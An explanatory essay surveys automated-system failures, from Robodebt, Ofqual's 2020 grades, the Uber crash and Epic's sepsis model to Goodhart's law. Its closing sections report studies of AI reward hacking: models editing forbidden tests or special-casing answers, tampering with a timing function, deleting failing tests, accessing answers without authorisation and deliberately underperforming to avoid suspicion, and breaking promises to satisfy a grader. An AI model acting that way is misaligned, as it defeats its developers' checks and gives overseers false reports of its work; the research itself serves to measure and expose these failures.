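A language model doesn't get tired and could read all 9,350 unflagged claims, but it might not catch the tool's errors. Liu and Gao tested whether language models catch such errors in software security, where programs called static analysers examine code for flaws without running it, and language models increasingly judge the results. They gave eleven model set-ups notes from an analyser and pairs of functions, one with a security flaw and the other with that flaw repaired. Some of the notes wrongly listed a safety check as missing (a false alarm) or as present (a false assurance).

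The models were good at rejecting false alarms, which never significantly lowered their accuracy. But false assurances reduced the share of real flaws they found by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same code. One model, deepseek-chat, disputed false alarms in 80% of its answers and false assurances in only 28%. When the researchers asked it only to check the notes, it refuted 76% of the false assurances, about the same as for false alarms. It was able to find the errors in false assurances but usually didn't check for them unless that was its only task.

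If models treat benefit claims the same way, a model used as a reviewer would mark many of the agency's wrong flags as doubtful but accept the tool's result when it cleared a claim. It would then be weakest on the 40 missed cases, the same ones human reviewers never see.

Telling the models to be careful did not reliably help. Rewording assurances as claims to verify raised deepseek-chat's accuracy by 18 points on the first set of functions, but the gain shrank to 7 points on new ones and could have been chance. Having the model reach its own verdict before it saw the notes did little against false assurances. A separate checking step followed by an audit worked better. The model checked each note against the code, and the audit then listed the notes the code contradicted. This raised deepseek-chat's accuracy under false assurances from 54% to 66% on 300 new pairs, but required twice as many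 calls to the model. A second model improved by half as much, which may have been chance.

Adding more models doesn't necessarily help either. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with AI teams of one manager and eight programmers. One task was to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but meeting both targets was impossible, so the agents had to choose between them. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' software than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with two other recent models and 5 points or less with two less capable ones.

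The researchers then tried giving each programmer a dedicated reviewer, having programmers review one another, and having the manager review everything. None of these reliably closed the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. The most reliable fix was to put one agent in charge of the whole system's safety, with authority to change anyone's code, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start.

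Agents in the original teams were less likely to test the finished software on real data, to discover that it harmed patients, or to fix the problem once they found it. Statistically, these three differences accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task. They accounted for much less on a second task, which was to build a news recommender. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model on that task, at 3 points. Srinivasan and colleagues used only Anthropic's models, and every agent in a team ran on the same one. Reviewers built on the same model as the programmers may well miss the same errors, so mixed-model teams might do better.

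These results suggest using a model for narrow checks that have a definite answer, such as whether the payslips support a flag. They give little reason to replace a caseworker with a general-purpose AI reviewer and expect it to notice whatever is wrong.

### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include many tools for hiring, policing and public benefits. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it safely. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the law mentions by name.

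Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The confirmations need to be separate because a second officer who just accepts the first one's opinion adds no independent check. But EU or national lawmakers can waive the rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider two checks disproportionate, and a false match can be especially serious in those settings.

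The article sets no minimum for how many errors reviewers must catch or how long they must spend on a case. A doctor with the right training and an override button could meet several of its conditions and still approve denials in bulk, although a regulator could argue that nobody can oversee a system "effectively" in 1.2 seconds. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the law's focus on the companies that provide systems, because that focus doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but the organisation that uses the system usually decides how many cases each reviewer must clear.

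None of these requirements applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Systems already in use by those dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly. But public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make their older systems comply, so a welfare agency that installs a tool before December 2027 could run it for more than two and a half years before Article 14 applies.

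## Rules and models that do not fit the cases they meet

A reviewer can correct an occasional wrong output, but a brittle specification can be wrong about every case of a type its designers did not provide for. Those cases are often ordinary, such as a person who works only half the year or a pedestrian who crosses the road away from a crossing.

### Robodebt

The Australian government used a scheme that became known as Robodebt to try to recover overpaid benefits. Between July 2015 and November 2019, it raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*.

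The scheme compared the income benefit recipients had reported with the pay their employers had declared for tax. If the two differed, the recipient had to go online and explain why. When someone didn't reply, couldn't explain the difference or agreed with the employer's figure, the welfare department divided that figure by the number of fortnights under review and recalculated the benefit as if the person had earned the same amount in each one.

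Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the tax year, loses the job, and claims benefit for the second half. Total earnings are A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 over the year's 26 fortnights. For simplicity, assume the full benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100.

| Each fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
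| Real income | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged income | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit paid | None claimed | A$550 |
| Benefit due on real income | None claimed | A$550 |
| Benefit due on averaged income | None claimed | A$100 |

This person reported everything correctly and owes nothing, but averaging produces a debt of A$450 for each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,850. Someone who really earned A$1,000 every fortnight and hid it while on benefit in the second half of the year would get the same bill, because their annual income is the same.

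Self-Employed Australia, an advocacy group, quotes the later public inquiry as finding that the department often averaged income over whatever employment dates the employer had given, rather than over a full year. With exact dates, the department would have spread the A$26,000 over the 13 working fortnights and found no debt, but they would not have helped a casual worker whose hours changed from one fortnight to the next.

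The scheme implicitly assumed that people's earnings hardly vary during the year. Professor Whiteford of the Australian National University, who analysed the scheme for the inquiry, writes in Austaxpolicy that this is unlikely to hold for people without standard full-time hours. It is especially unlikely for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. People with steady full-time jobs fit the assumption much better but are much less likely to claim benefits.

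The fault lasted partly because the scheme left recipients to disprove the debts. The department could raise a debt without payslips, while a recipient might have to account for work done as far back as 2010. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) records heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. Whiteford gave his own warning in 2017, when he thought "they can't possibly have done that", according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* reports that a tribunal also rejected income averaging in numerous individual appeals. A successful appeal could cancel one person's debt without changing the rule that had produced it, and the government kept the scheme going.

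In 2023, the report *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* concluded that averaging, as the department used it, was neither accurate nor lawful. Victims had already settled a class action in 2021, which paid out about A$112 million, but that settlement did not account for what the inquiry later uncovered. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a new settlement, under which the government will pay another A$475 million in compensation, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The broadcaster SBS reports about 125,000 registered claimants, which would make the average payment about A$3,800.

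### England's 2020 A-level grades

In March 2020, the pandemic led England to cancel its school exams, including A-levels, which largely determine who gets into which university. The exam regulator, Ofqual, asked teachers to estimate each pupil's grade in each subject and to rank the pupils. The estimates were generous and would have raised the proportion of A* grades, the highest, from 7.7% to 13.9% in a single year. Some schools had also been more generous than others, so using the estimates would have penalised pupils with strict teachers.

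Ofqual therefore used a statistical model, which it describes in Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications*. The model predicted how many of each grade a school should get in a subject from the school's past results, adjusted for how well this year's pupils had done in earlier exams. In simplified form, the calculation for each grade was:

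*P* = *C* + *r* × (*q* − *p*)

Here *P* is the share of this year's pupils who will get the grade, and *C* is the share who got it at that school in recent years. National data on pupils with similar earlier results give two predictions, *q* for this year's pupils and *p* for the school's past ones. The share of pupils whose earlier results are available is *r*. Once the model had set the number of each grade, pupils received the grades in the order their teachers had ranked them.

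In a school where nobody has recently earned an A* in mathematics, *C* is zero. Suppose earlier exam results predict an A* for 10% of this year's class and 5% of past classes, and 80% of the pupils have such results on record. The model then allows A*s for 0.8 × (10% − 5%), or 4%, of the class, which is less than one pupil in a class of 20. If this year's class looked no stronger than past ones, the figure would be zero. A brilliant mathematician whom the teacher ranked first would still get only the best grade the model gave the school.

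The model assumed that a school's results change only when the ability of its intake changes. This assumption did not suit exceptional pupils at schools with weak records, or schools that were improving. Ofqual had considered the improving schools, but said in its response to a public consultation that the model would not reflect trends in improvement because of "the risk of unfairness".

If a school had fewer than 15 pupils in a subject, counting past entries as well as current ones, the model gave more weight to the teachers' estimates, because past percentages are a poor guide to the results of a small class. In a class of five, each pupil is 20% of the total. Teachers' estimates tended to be generous, so pupils in small classes tended to gain. Small A-level classes are more common in private schools and in less popular subjects, so a pupil at a private school had a better chance of keeping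 a generous grade than one at a large state college.

Richer pupils did not do better in every comparison. In Ofqual's *Annex Q*, the differences between teachers' estimates and the model's grades were larger for better-off pupils at A and A*, but larger for poorer pupils at lower grades. These figures group pupils by social background, not class size, so they are compatible with an advantage for small classes.

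Ofqual had tested the model on results from 2019. In 51 of 55 A-level subjects, the model predicted more than 90% of pupils' grades to within one grade. Such a test can easily miss a fault that affects exceptional pupils, because there are few of them in any year. It also counts a one-grade error as a success, although a pupil can lose a university place over one grade.

A few days after pupils saw their results in August, the authorities responded to protests by giving each pupil the higher of the teacher's estimate and the model's grade, as Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) records. This removed the ceiling on exceptional pupils but brought back the unfairness Ofqual had been trying to prevent, since pupils with generous teachers now did better than equally able pupils with strict ones.

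### The Uber crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no pedestrian crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software did. The car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet away, and tracked her until it hit her, but never classified her as a pedestrian.

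| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
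| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The software predicted where an object would go from its past positions and a typical goal for that kind of object. A vehicle's goal, for example, was to follow its lane. The software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crossing, so it could predict that one would cross only from her past positions, which it discarded whenever it changed her classification. It therefore treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, most of which seemed to be standing still or travelling along the next lane.

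The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. To prevent false alarms from making the car brake violently, Uber's engineers had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard. The car travelled about 60 feet during that second. By then it could not avoid the woman, and the engineers had programmed it to brake hard only if that could prevent a collision, not if it would only make one less severe. The car sounded an alert, began to slow gently, and hit her at 39 mph. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking because the two sets of radar might interfere with each other. Tests by Volvo and a British research centre suggest that the factory system might have prevented the crash or reduced the impact.

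Uber knew that people crossed the road outside crosswalks. Its test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, its operators had reported meeting such pedestrians, and its training covered them. The software could go on lacking a case for them because each car carried an operator who was supposed to step in when the software could not cope. As long as operators did so, the omission had no visible consequences. The operator that night, whom prosecutors later charged, was streaming a video on her phone. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators among the contributing factors. Several months before the crash, Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one.

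After the crash, Uber changed its software to treat crossing the road as a possible goal for any pedestrian and to keep an object's past positions when its classification changed. Uber also removed the one-second delay. In the company's own simulation of the crash, the new software identified the woman 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. The result supports these repairs, but the simulation tested a situation the engineers had just spent months studying.

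### The Epic sepsis model

In the Uber case, investigators could identify the missing rule. A trained model has no such rules to inspect, and its fault may lie in the data used to train it. Epic Systems, whose software more than half of American hospitals use, built a model to warn doctors when a patient may be developing sepsis. The model calculates a risk score every 15 to 20 minutes from the patient's electronic records.

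Researchers at the University of Michigan compared the scores with what happened to patients in their own hospital. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, studied 38,455 hospital stays:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

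The model missed 67% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. It also added little to what doctors already knew. Only 183 of the patients it correctly identified had not received antibiotics promptly, which is one for every 38 hospital stays with an alert.

The usual summary measure for such a model is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than one without it. A coin toss would give 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three outside studies and found a similar AUC of 0.65.

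The difference came mainly from how sepsis was labelled in the training data. According to University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic trained the model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and treated the time a clinician intervened as the start of the illness. This assumes that clinicians recognise sepsis when it begins. An alert is most useful when they have missed it, but the training data would record those cases late or not at all.

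A later study measured how much the model depended on doctors' own suspicions. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, looked for signs that doctors suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics or a blood culture. They then recalculated the model's performance on 77,582 hospital stays, leaving out the later predictions:

| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis cases caught | Precision |
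|---|---|---|---|
| All, until the patient left hospital | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any sign that doctors suspected it | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

About 5% of the patients had sepsis, so by the last row the alerts were no more precise than picking patients at random. Some of the decline may be because fewer test results are available early in a stay. Still, a model that performs well only after doctors have ordered treatment is of little use as a warning.

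In response to the 2021 study, Epic said that the researchers' scenario lacked "the required validation, analysis, and tuning" that hospitals should do first, according to Tech Brew (2021). Hospitals should test a model on their own patients, but Michigan's alert threshold of six was within Epic's recommended range, and changing it would not have affected the AUC, which covers all thresholds. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides had defined the onset of sepsis differently.

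The fault lasted because tests that used Epic's label could not reveal it, and many hospitals installed the model without testing it themselves. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals in which the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. A hospital with very sick patients could therefore expect worse performance than the vendor's average.

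### The replacement model in 2026

Epic released a second version in 2022, and the first test of it across several health systems was published in February 2026. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems. The new model's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it outperformed the old model at every site. The AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis, so Epic seems to have largely fixed the original fault.

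Even after each site had adjusted the model to its own past patients, the same score meant different things in different places. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed an alert threshold of 37, while the University of Michigan needed one of 14. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more cases, and if Emory had used Michigan's, its doctors would have received many more false alarms.

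At those thresholds, between 13% and 26% of alerts were correct, so doctors would need to examine roughly four to eight patients to find one with sepsis. The figures leave out 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. Those patients met the criteria within their first hour, before a blood count was available, and Epic advises against using the model's scores at that stage.

In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original model, four years after the Michigan study provided evidence that it was faulty.

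### Models that test equally well but behave differently

Retraining Epic's first model on the same labels would probably have reproduced its weakness. In other cases, two models produced by the same training process pass the same test but fail in different ways. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out test data. If those models behave differently under new conditions, developers cannot tell from the test which one to use.

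A simple model of an epidemic shows how this can happen. Let *β* be the rate at which an infected person infects others, and *D* the number of days a person stays infectious. Early on, when almost everyone can still catch the disease, the number of infected people grows at a daily rate of about *β* − 1/*D*. We can estimate this difference from case counts, but not *β* and *D* separately.

| | *β* | *D* | Early growth per day | Infected at the peak |
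|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast A | 0.30 | 5 days | 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10 | About 6% of the population |
| Forecast B | 0.15 | 20 days | 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.10 | About 30% of the population |

Both forecasts fit the early data equally well, but in a city of a million people they differ by about 240,000 infections at the peak. D'Amour and colleagues found that which forecast a program produces can depend on the value of *D* at which it starts searching. More data from the same early weeks would hardly help. A forecaster needs different evidence, such as a study of how long patients remain infectious.

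Large models have millions of adjustable numbers, so they can fit the same data in many different ways. Training usually starts from random values, which are determined by a number called the random seed. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the seed. On ordinary photographs, the copies had almost identical accuracy, averaging 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, average accuracy fell to 19.7%, and the standard deviation was more than 20 times as large. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs did not predict its accuracy on pixelated ones.

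A medical model that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina showed a similar pattern. The performance of ten copies varied more on pictures from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. Two copies gave similarly reliable risk estimates for the four familiar cameras, but their estimates diverged on the fifth. A clinic that bought a new camera could therefore have a good or a bad model depending on a random number used in training.

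Variation between seeds can also mislead buyers who compare products. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) calculates that if accuracy in medical imaging varies by 1% between seeds, researchers need a difference of more than 3% to be confident that one method is better. Most published comparisons have smaller differences or too few test cases.

D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests, which check a model under the particular conditions it will face, such as different cameras or groups of patients. These tests would have helped in most of the cases above, but someone has to think of the condition first. Uber could easily have staged a test with a person pushing a bicycle across an empty road, because its staff knew that people did this. Developers would find it harder to test a model for a camera that has not been built yet.

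### Instructions with more than one reading

With a language model, the gap is often in the instruction. A request may have several reasonable readings, and the model has to act on one. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) tested whether comparing a model's answers to a repeated request reveals this ambiguity, using programming tasks from which the researchers had removed details. The models' answers became less consistent on average. But on a large fraction of the tasks, a model settled on the same reading every time, so comparing its answers would not have revealed the ambiguity, and the reading it settled on could be wrong.

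The consequences are more serious when an agent can act on its reading of an instruction. Suppose an engineer tells an agent to delete "the old database" and two databases fit the description. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tests five set-ups built on the coding agents OpenCode, Claude Code and Codex. It uses 69 families of tasks in running and maintaining software, all modelled on real incidents. The tests vary how clearly the instruction states the aim and the target, and how much damage a mistake could do, but keep the correct safe action the same. Ambiguity about the target was the main reason that agents acted on the wrong thing. Signs that a mistake would cause widespread damage only weakly affected what the agents did, although a careful engineer would stop and ask on seeing them.

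## Systems that score well on the wrong measure

Medical cost was a poor proxy for illness from the start. Other measures, such as test scores or comment counts, can be reasonable guides to what people care about, but they become worse guides when a firm, a ranking program or a training process searches for whatever scores highest.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once somebody uses it to control things, according to *Embedded Agency* (2019). Most people know Goodhart's law in a shorter form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) set out to test this version mathematically.

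In the simplest case, a high score is misleading even though nobody cheats. A firm tests job applicants, and each score is the sum of the applicant's ability and luck on the day. Ability and luck are independent, and each follows a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 10 points. One applicant scores 30. Because ability and luck vary in the same way, the best estimate is that each contributed 15 points. The applicant's expected ability is therefore one and a half standard deviations above average, although reading the score as pure ability would put it at three.

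The general formula covers tests with more or less luck in them. If *m* is the score, *σ*<sub>V</sub> the standard deviation of the true value and *σ*<sub>N</sub> that of the noise, all measured from an average of zero, then:

expected true value = *m* × *σ*<sub>V</sub>² / (*σ*<sub>V</sub>² + *σ*<sub>N</sub>²)

When ability and luck have equal spreads, the fraction is one half. If luck had a standard deviation of 20 points, the fraction would be 100/500, or one fifth, and the expected ability for a score of 30 would be 6.

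The gap between score and ability grows as the firm becomes choosier. The third column below gives the top scorer's expected ability. The last column includes the effect of a recording mistake that gives one applicant in 1,000 an extra 500 points.

| Applicants tested | Average top score | Expected ability of the top scorer | The same, with rare recording mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22 | 11 | 11 |
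| 100 | 35 | 18 | 16 |
| 1,000 | 46 | 23 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 54 | 27 | 11 |

Without the mistakes, testing more people always helps, but the more people the firm tests, the more disappointed it will be if it takes the scores literally. *Embedded Agency* calls this the regressional form of Goodhart's law and considers it the easiest form to overcome, because anyone who knows how noisy the test is can discount the scores.

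With these scoring mistakes, a firm that tests 1,000 people hires someone worse, on average, than a firm that tests 100. Among 10,000 applicants, about ten have 500 points they didn't earn. They take all the top places, so the firm is in effect choosing the best of ten. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the error, meaning how often very large errors occur. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, in which pushing the measure further doesn't help the goal, from a strong one, in which it does harm. The danger comes from long-tailed errors, so a designer who knows only that a proxy correlates well with the goal in ordinary cases doesn't know whether it is safe to optimise.

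All of this is a selection effect, and the applicants themselves stay the same. But if some of them buy the answers in advance, their scores go up without any change in ability, and the discount the firm worked out from honest applicants no longer applies. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) uses a classification by Manheim and Garrabrant in which this is the adversarial form of Goodhart's law.

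A second test can help to distinguish a lucky score from a bought one. An honest applicant who scored 30 will score about 15 next time, on average, because luck doesn't repeat, but one who has bought the answers to both tests will score 30 again. A measure that somebody is gaming can therefore look more reliable than one that nobody is gaming.

### Facebook's points for anger

In January 2018 Facebook introduced a measure for its news feed called "meaningful social interactions". Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said the measure would help to prioritise "personal connection", according to Gizmodo. No program can observe whether an exchange is meaningful, so Facebook gave points for things it could count, including likes, comments and emoji reactions such as "love", "sad" and "angry".

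From 2017, Facebook's ranking algorithm counted a reaction as five likes, according to internal documents reported in the Washington Post (Merrill and Oremus, 2021). One reason was that posts with many reactions tended to keep people on the site. Another was that choosing an emoji takes an extra step, so it seemed to indicate a stronger response (Nieman Lab, 2021). But the rule gave anger and love the same value. A post with 400 likes would earn 400 points, while one with 100 likes and 80 angry reactions would earn 500, although fewer than half as many people responded to it.

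Comments had the same weakness, because people also comment when they object to something. In 2018, Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook about the effects of its new ranking (Wall Street Journal, 2021). A BuzzFeed post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed for publishing it or arguing with each other about race. Meanwhile, BuzzFeed's news videos and its articles about animals and self-care were struggling to find an audience.

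The ranking program only selected posts with high scores. But a publisher that sees the results has a reason to produce more quarrelsome posts, and the measure then changes what people write as well as what they see.

A Facebook employee warned early on that the weighting could lead to a "higher ratio of controversial than agreeable content" and let in more spam, abuse and clickbait, according to The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*. Facebook put together the first version in just over a month, according to an internal note from December 2017 quoted by CNN. A spokeswoman replied that a "significant amount" of research had gone into the change, that the company had tested several versions, and that it had already used likes, comments and shares in its ranking.

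*How Facebook Fills the Feed* reports that internal research in 2018 found that posts with many angry reactions were more likely to contain misinformation, toxic material about politics, or anti-vaccine content. It adds that surveyed users disliked seeing angry reactions on their own posts. Facebook later reduced the weight of the angry reaction, which limited the spread of the harmful content, and eventually cut it to zero. That effect is better evidence than the 2018 correlation that the weighting contributed to the spread, because angry reactions might simply have accompanied bad posts that would have spread anyway.

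The final cut had no effect on engagement, according to *Facebook prioritized ‘angry’ emoji reaction posts in news feeds*, a blog post about the Washington Post's report. If so, by the end the points for anger weren't bringing Facebook the attention they were meant to attract.

Leaked documents are a patchy record, and they come from one company. Milli and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content*, studied Twitter from the outside. They compared the tweets each user saw under Twitter's engagement-based ranking with those the user would have seen in chronological order, and asked users about both. The ranking amplified emotionally charged tweets and tweets hostile to the other political side, and users did not prefer its political tweets to the chronological ones. Ranking by users' stated preferences reduced the angry and hostile material,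 but it also risked showing people more of what their own side thinks.

### How training rewards whatever the grader accepts

A publisher may deliberately work out what Facebook's ranking rewards, but a language model can come to exploit a measure through ordinary reinforcement learning, without anyone planning it. In this kind of training, the model attempts a task many times, and a program called a grader scores each attempt. The training software then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely, and the process repeats over a great many tasks.

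Suppose a model is being trained to write a function that checks whether a number is prime. The grader runs each attempt on a few test numbers, such as 7 and 9, and awards a point if all the answers are right. Of 100 attempts, five work for any number, ten only list the answers for the test numbers, and 85 fail. The first 15 all get a point. If the next training update doubles the frequency of both successful approaches, 10% of attempts will be real solutions and 20% will be fakes. The developer will see the pass rate rise from 15% to 30%, but two-thirds of the passing functions will work only on the test numbers.

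The fakes are an example of reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measure used for training or grading without doing the intended task. The training process can't distinguish them from real solutions, because the training software receives only the grader's point. A better grader would test numbers that the model has not seen. That would eliminate the list of answers, but not any tricks that the better grader also misses.

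### Tests that no honest program can pass

Reward hacking is hard to count because somebody has to read the code to tell whether a program passed its tests properly or by a trick. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided this problem by making the tests wrong. They altered tasks from LiveCodeBench, which has short, self-contained programming problems, and SWE-bench, which has faults in real software that spans many files. In one version of each task, they changed a single expected answer so that, for example, a function that should return 2 had to return 3. In the other, they added a test that contradicted an existing one.

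Zhong and colleagues instructed the models to follow the written description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was flawed. Any pass therefore meant that the model had cheated. For the SWE-bench tasks, they also ran the known correct repair against the altered tests and discarded any task where the repair still passed.

The eight models tested were all from 2025: OpenAI's GPT-5, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 3.7, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder. On the SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time when one test expected a wrong answer and 54% of the time when two tests conflicted. On the short problems where one test expected a wrong answer, it cheated 2.9% of the time.

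Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, which the instructions had forbidden. OpenAI's models used a wider range of tricks. Some of their programs recognised the test case and returned the expected answer. Others counted how many times the test had called them and gave a different answer the second time, and others returned an object designed to equal anything.

Small changes in the set-up had large effects. On short problems with conflicting tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under looser instructions and 1% under the strict ones. On SWE-bench, looser instructions raised its rate only from 54% to 66%. Hiding the tests brought successful cheating close to zero but made the models worse at ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only restored ordinary performance and stopped the models from editing them, but did not stop the other ways of cheating.

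In the main experiment, a model that failed the tests got feedback and had to submit again, up to a fixed number of turns, even though it had been told to stop if the tests were flawed. The most revealing change Zhong and colleagues made was to let models end the task by asking for a human. GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tests then fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. Much of the cheating by these two models therefore depended on a set-up that gave them no acceptable way to fail. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less, so this explanation doesn't cover every model.

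These percentages come from tasks built to be impossible, so they don't estimate how often the models cheat in everyday programming, where most tests can be passed honestly. But models also cheat on ordinary tasks. Zhong and colleagues cite a developer whose AI assistant deleted a file of failing tests, and a finding by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, that o3 had tampered with a timing function to falsify its score.

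Newer models do not reliably cheat less. In the 2025 tests, Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7, but OpenAI's models showed less improvement. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence about later models. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same tools. The model's intermediate submissions had included code that leaked information about the hidden tests. Anthropic documented a case in which Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then handed in a deliberately imperfect solution on the grounds that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

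### Following the grader or the developer

A model could learn a separate trick for each kind of test, or it could learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI call this more general strategy reward-seeking. It is difficult to detect because, when the grader rewards the right thing, a reward-seeking model behaves identically to one that does what its developers intend.

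To separate them, the researchers changed what a model had learned about its grader. They made two copies of the same model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and style guides. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are the other way round. Both copies then do the same programming tasks. If *R*<sub>1</sub> is how often the first copy uses a style when the grader is supposed to like it, and *R*<sub>2</sub> is how often the second copy uses that style when users are supposed to like it, then:

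gap in favour of the grader = *R*<sub>1</sub> − *R*<sub>2</sub>

A positive gap means the model's code follows the grader's preferences more than the users'. The documents describe only what each party prefers, not how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on models they had trained to please a particular party. It identified the right party in most tests, but a model trained to please users appeared to lean slightly towards the grader in three of the four task sets. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that model, which is plausible because the original model already leaned towards the grader.

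They then applied the method to checkpoints of o3, which are copies saved at different stages of training. These came from a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training, so they are not the o3 that OpenAI released. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor never to use a certain editing tool, but could finish its task only by using it. In the invented documents, either the grader or OpenAI's leadership rewarded finishing the task, and the other rewarded honesty.

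| How often o3 broke its promise | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late checkpoint | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's 87% is close to its rate before it had seen any of the documents. Documents saying that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty barely changed its behavior, while documents saying that the grader wanted honesty nearly stopped the lying. A second test, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying a report, showed the same pattern.

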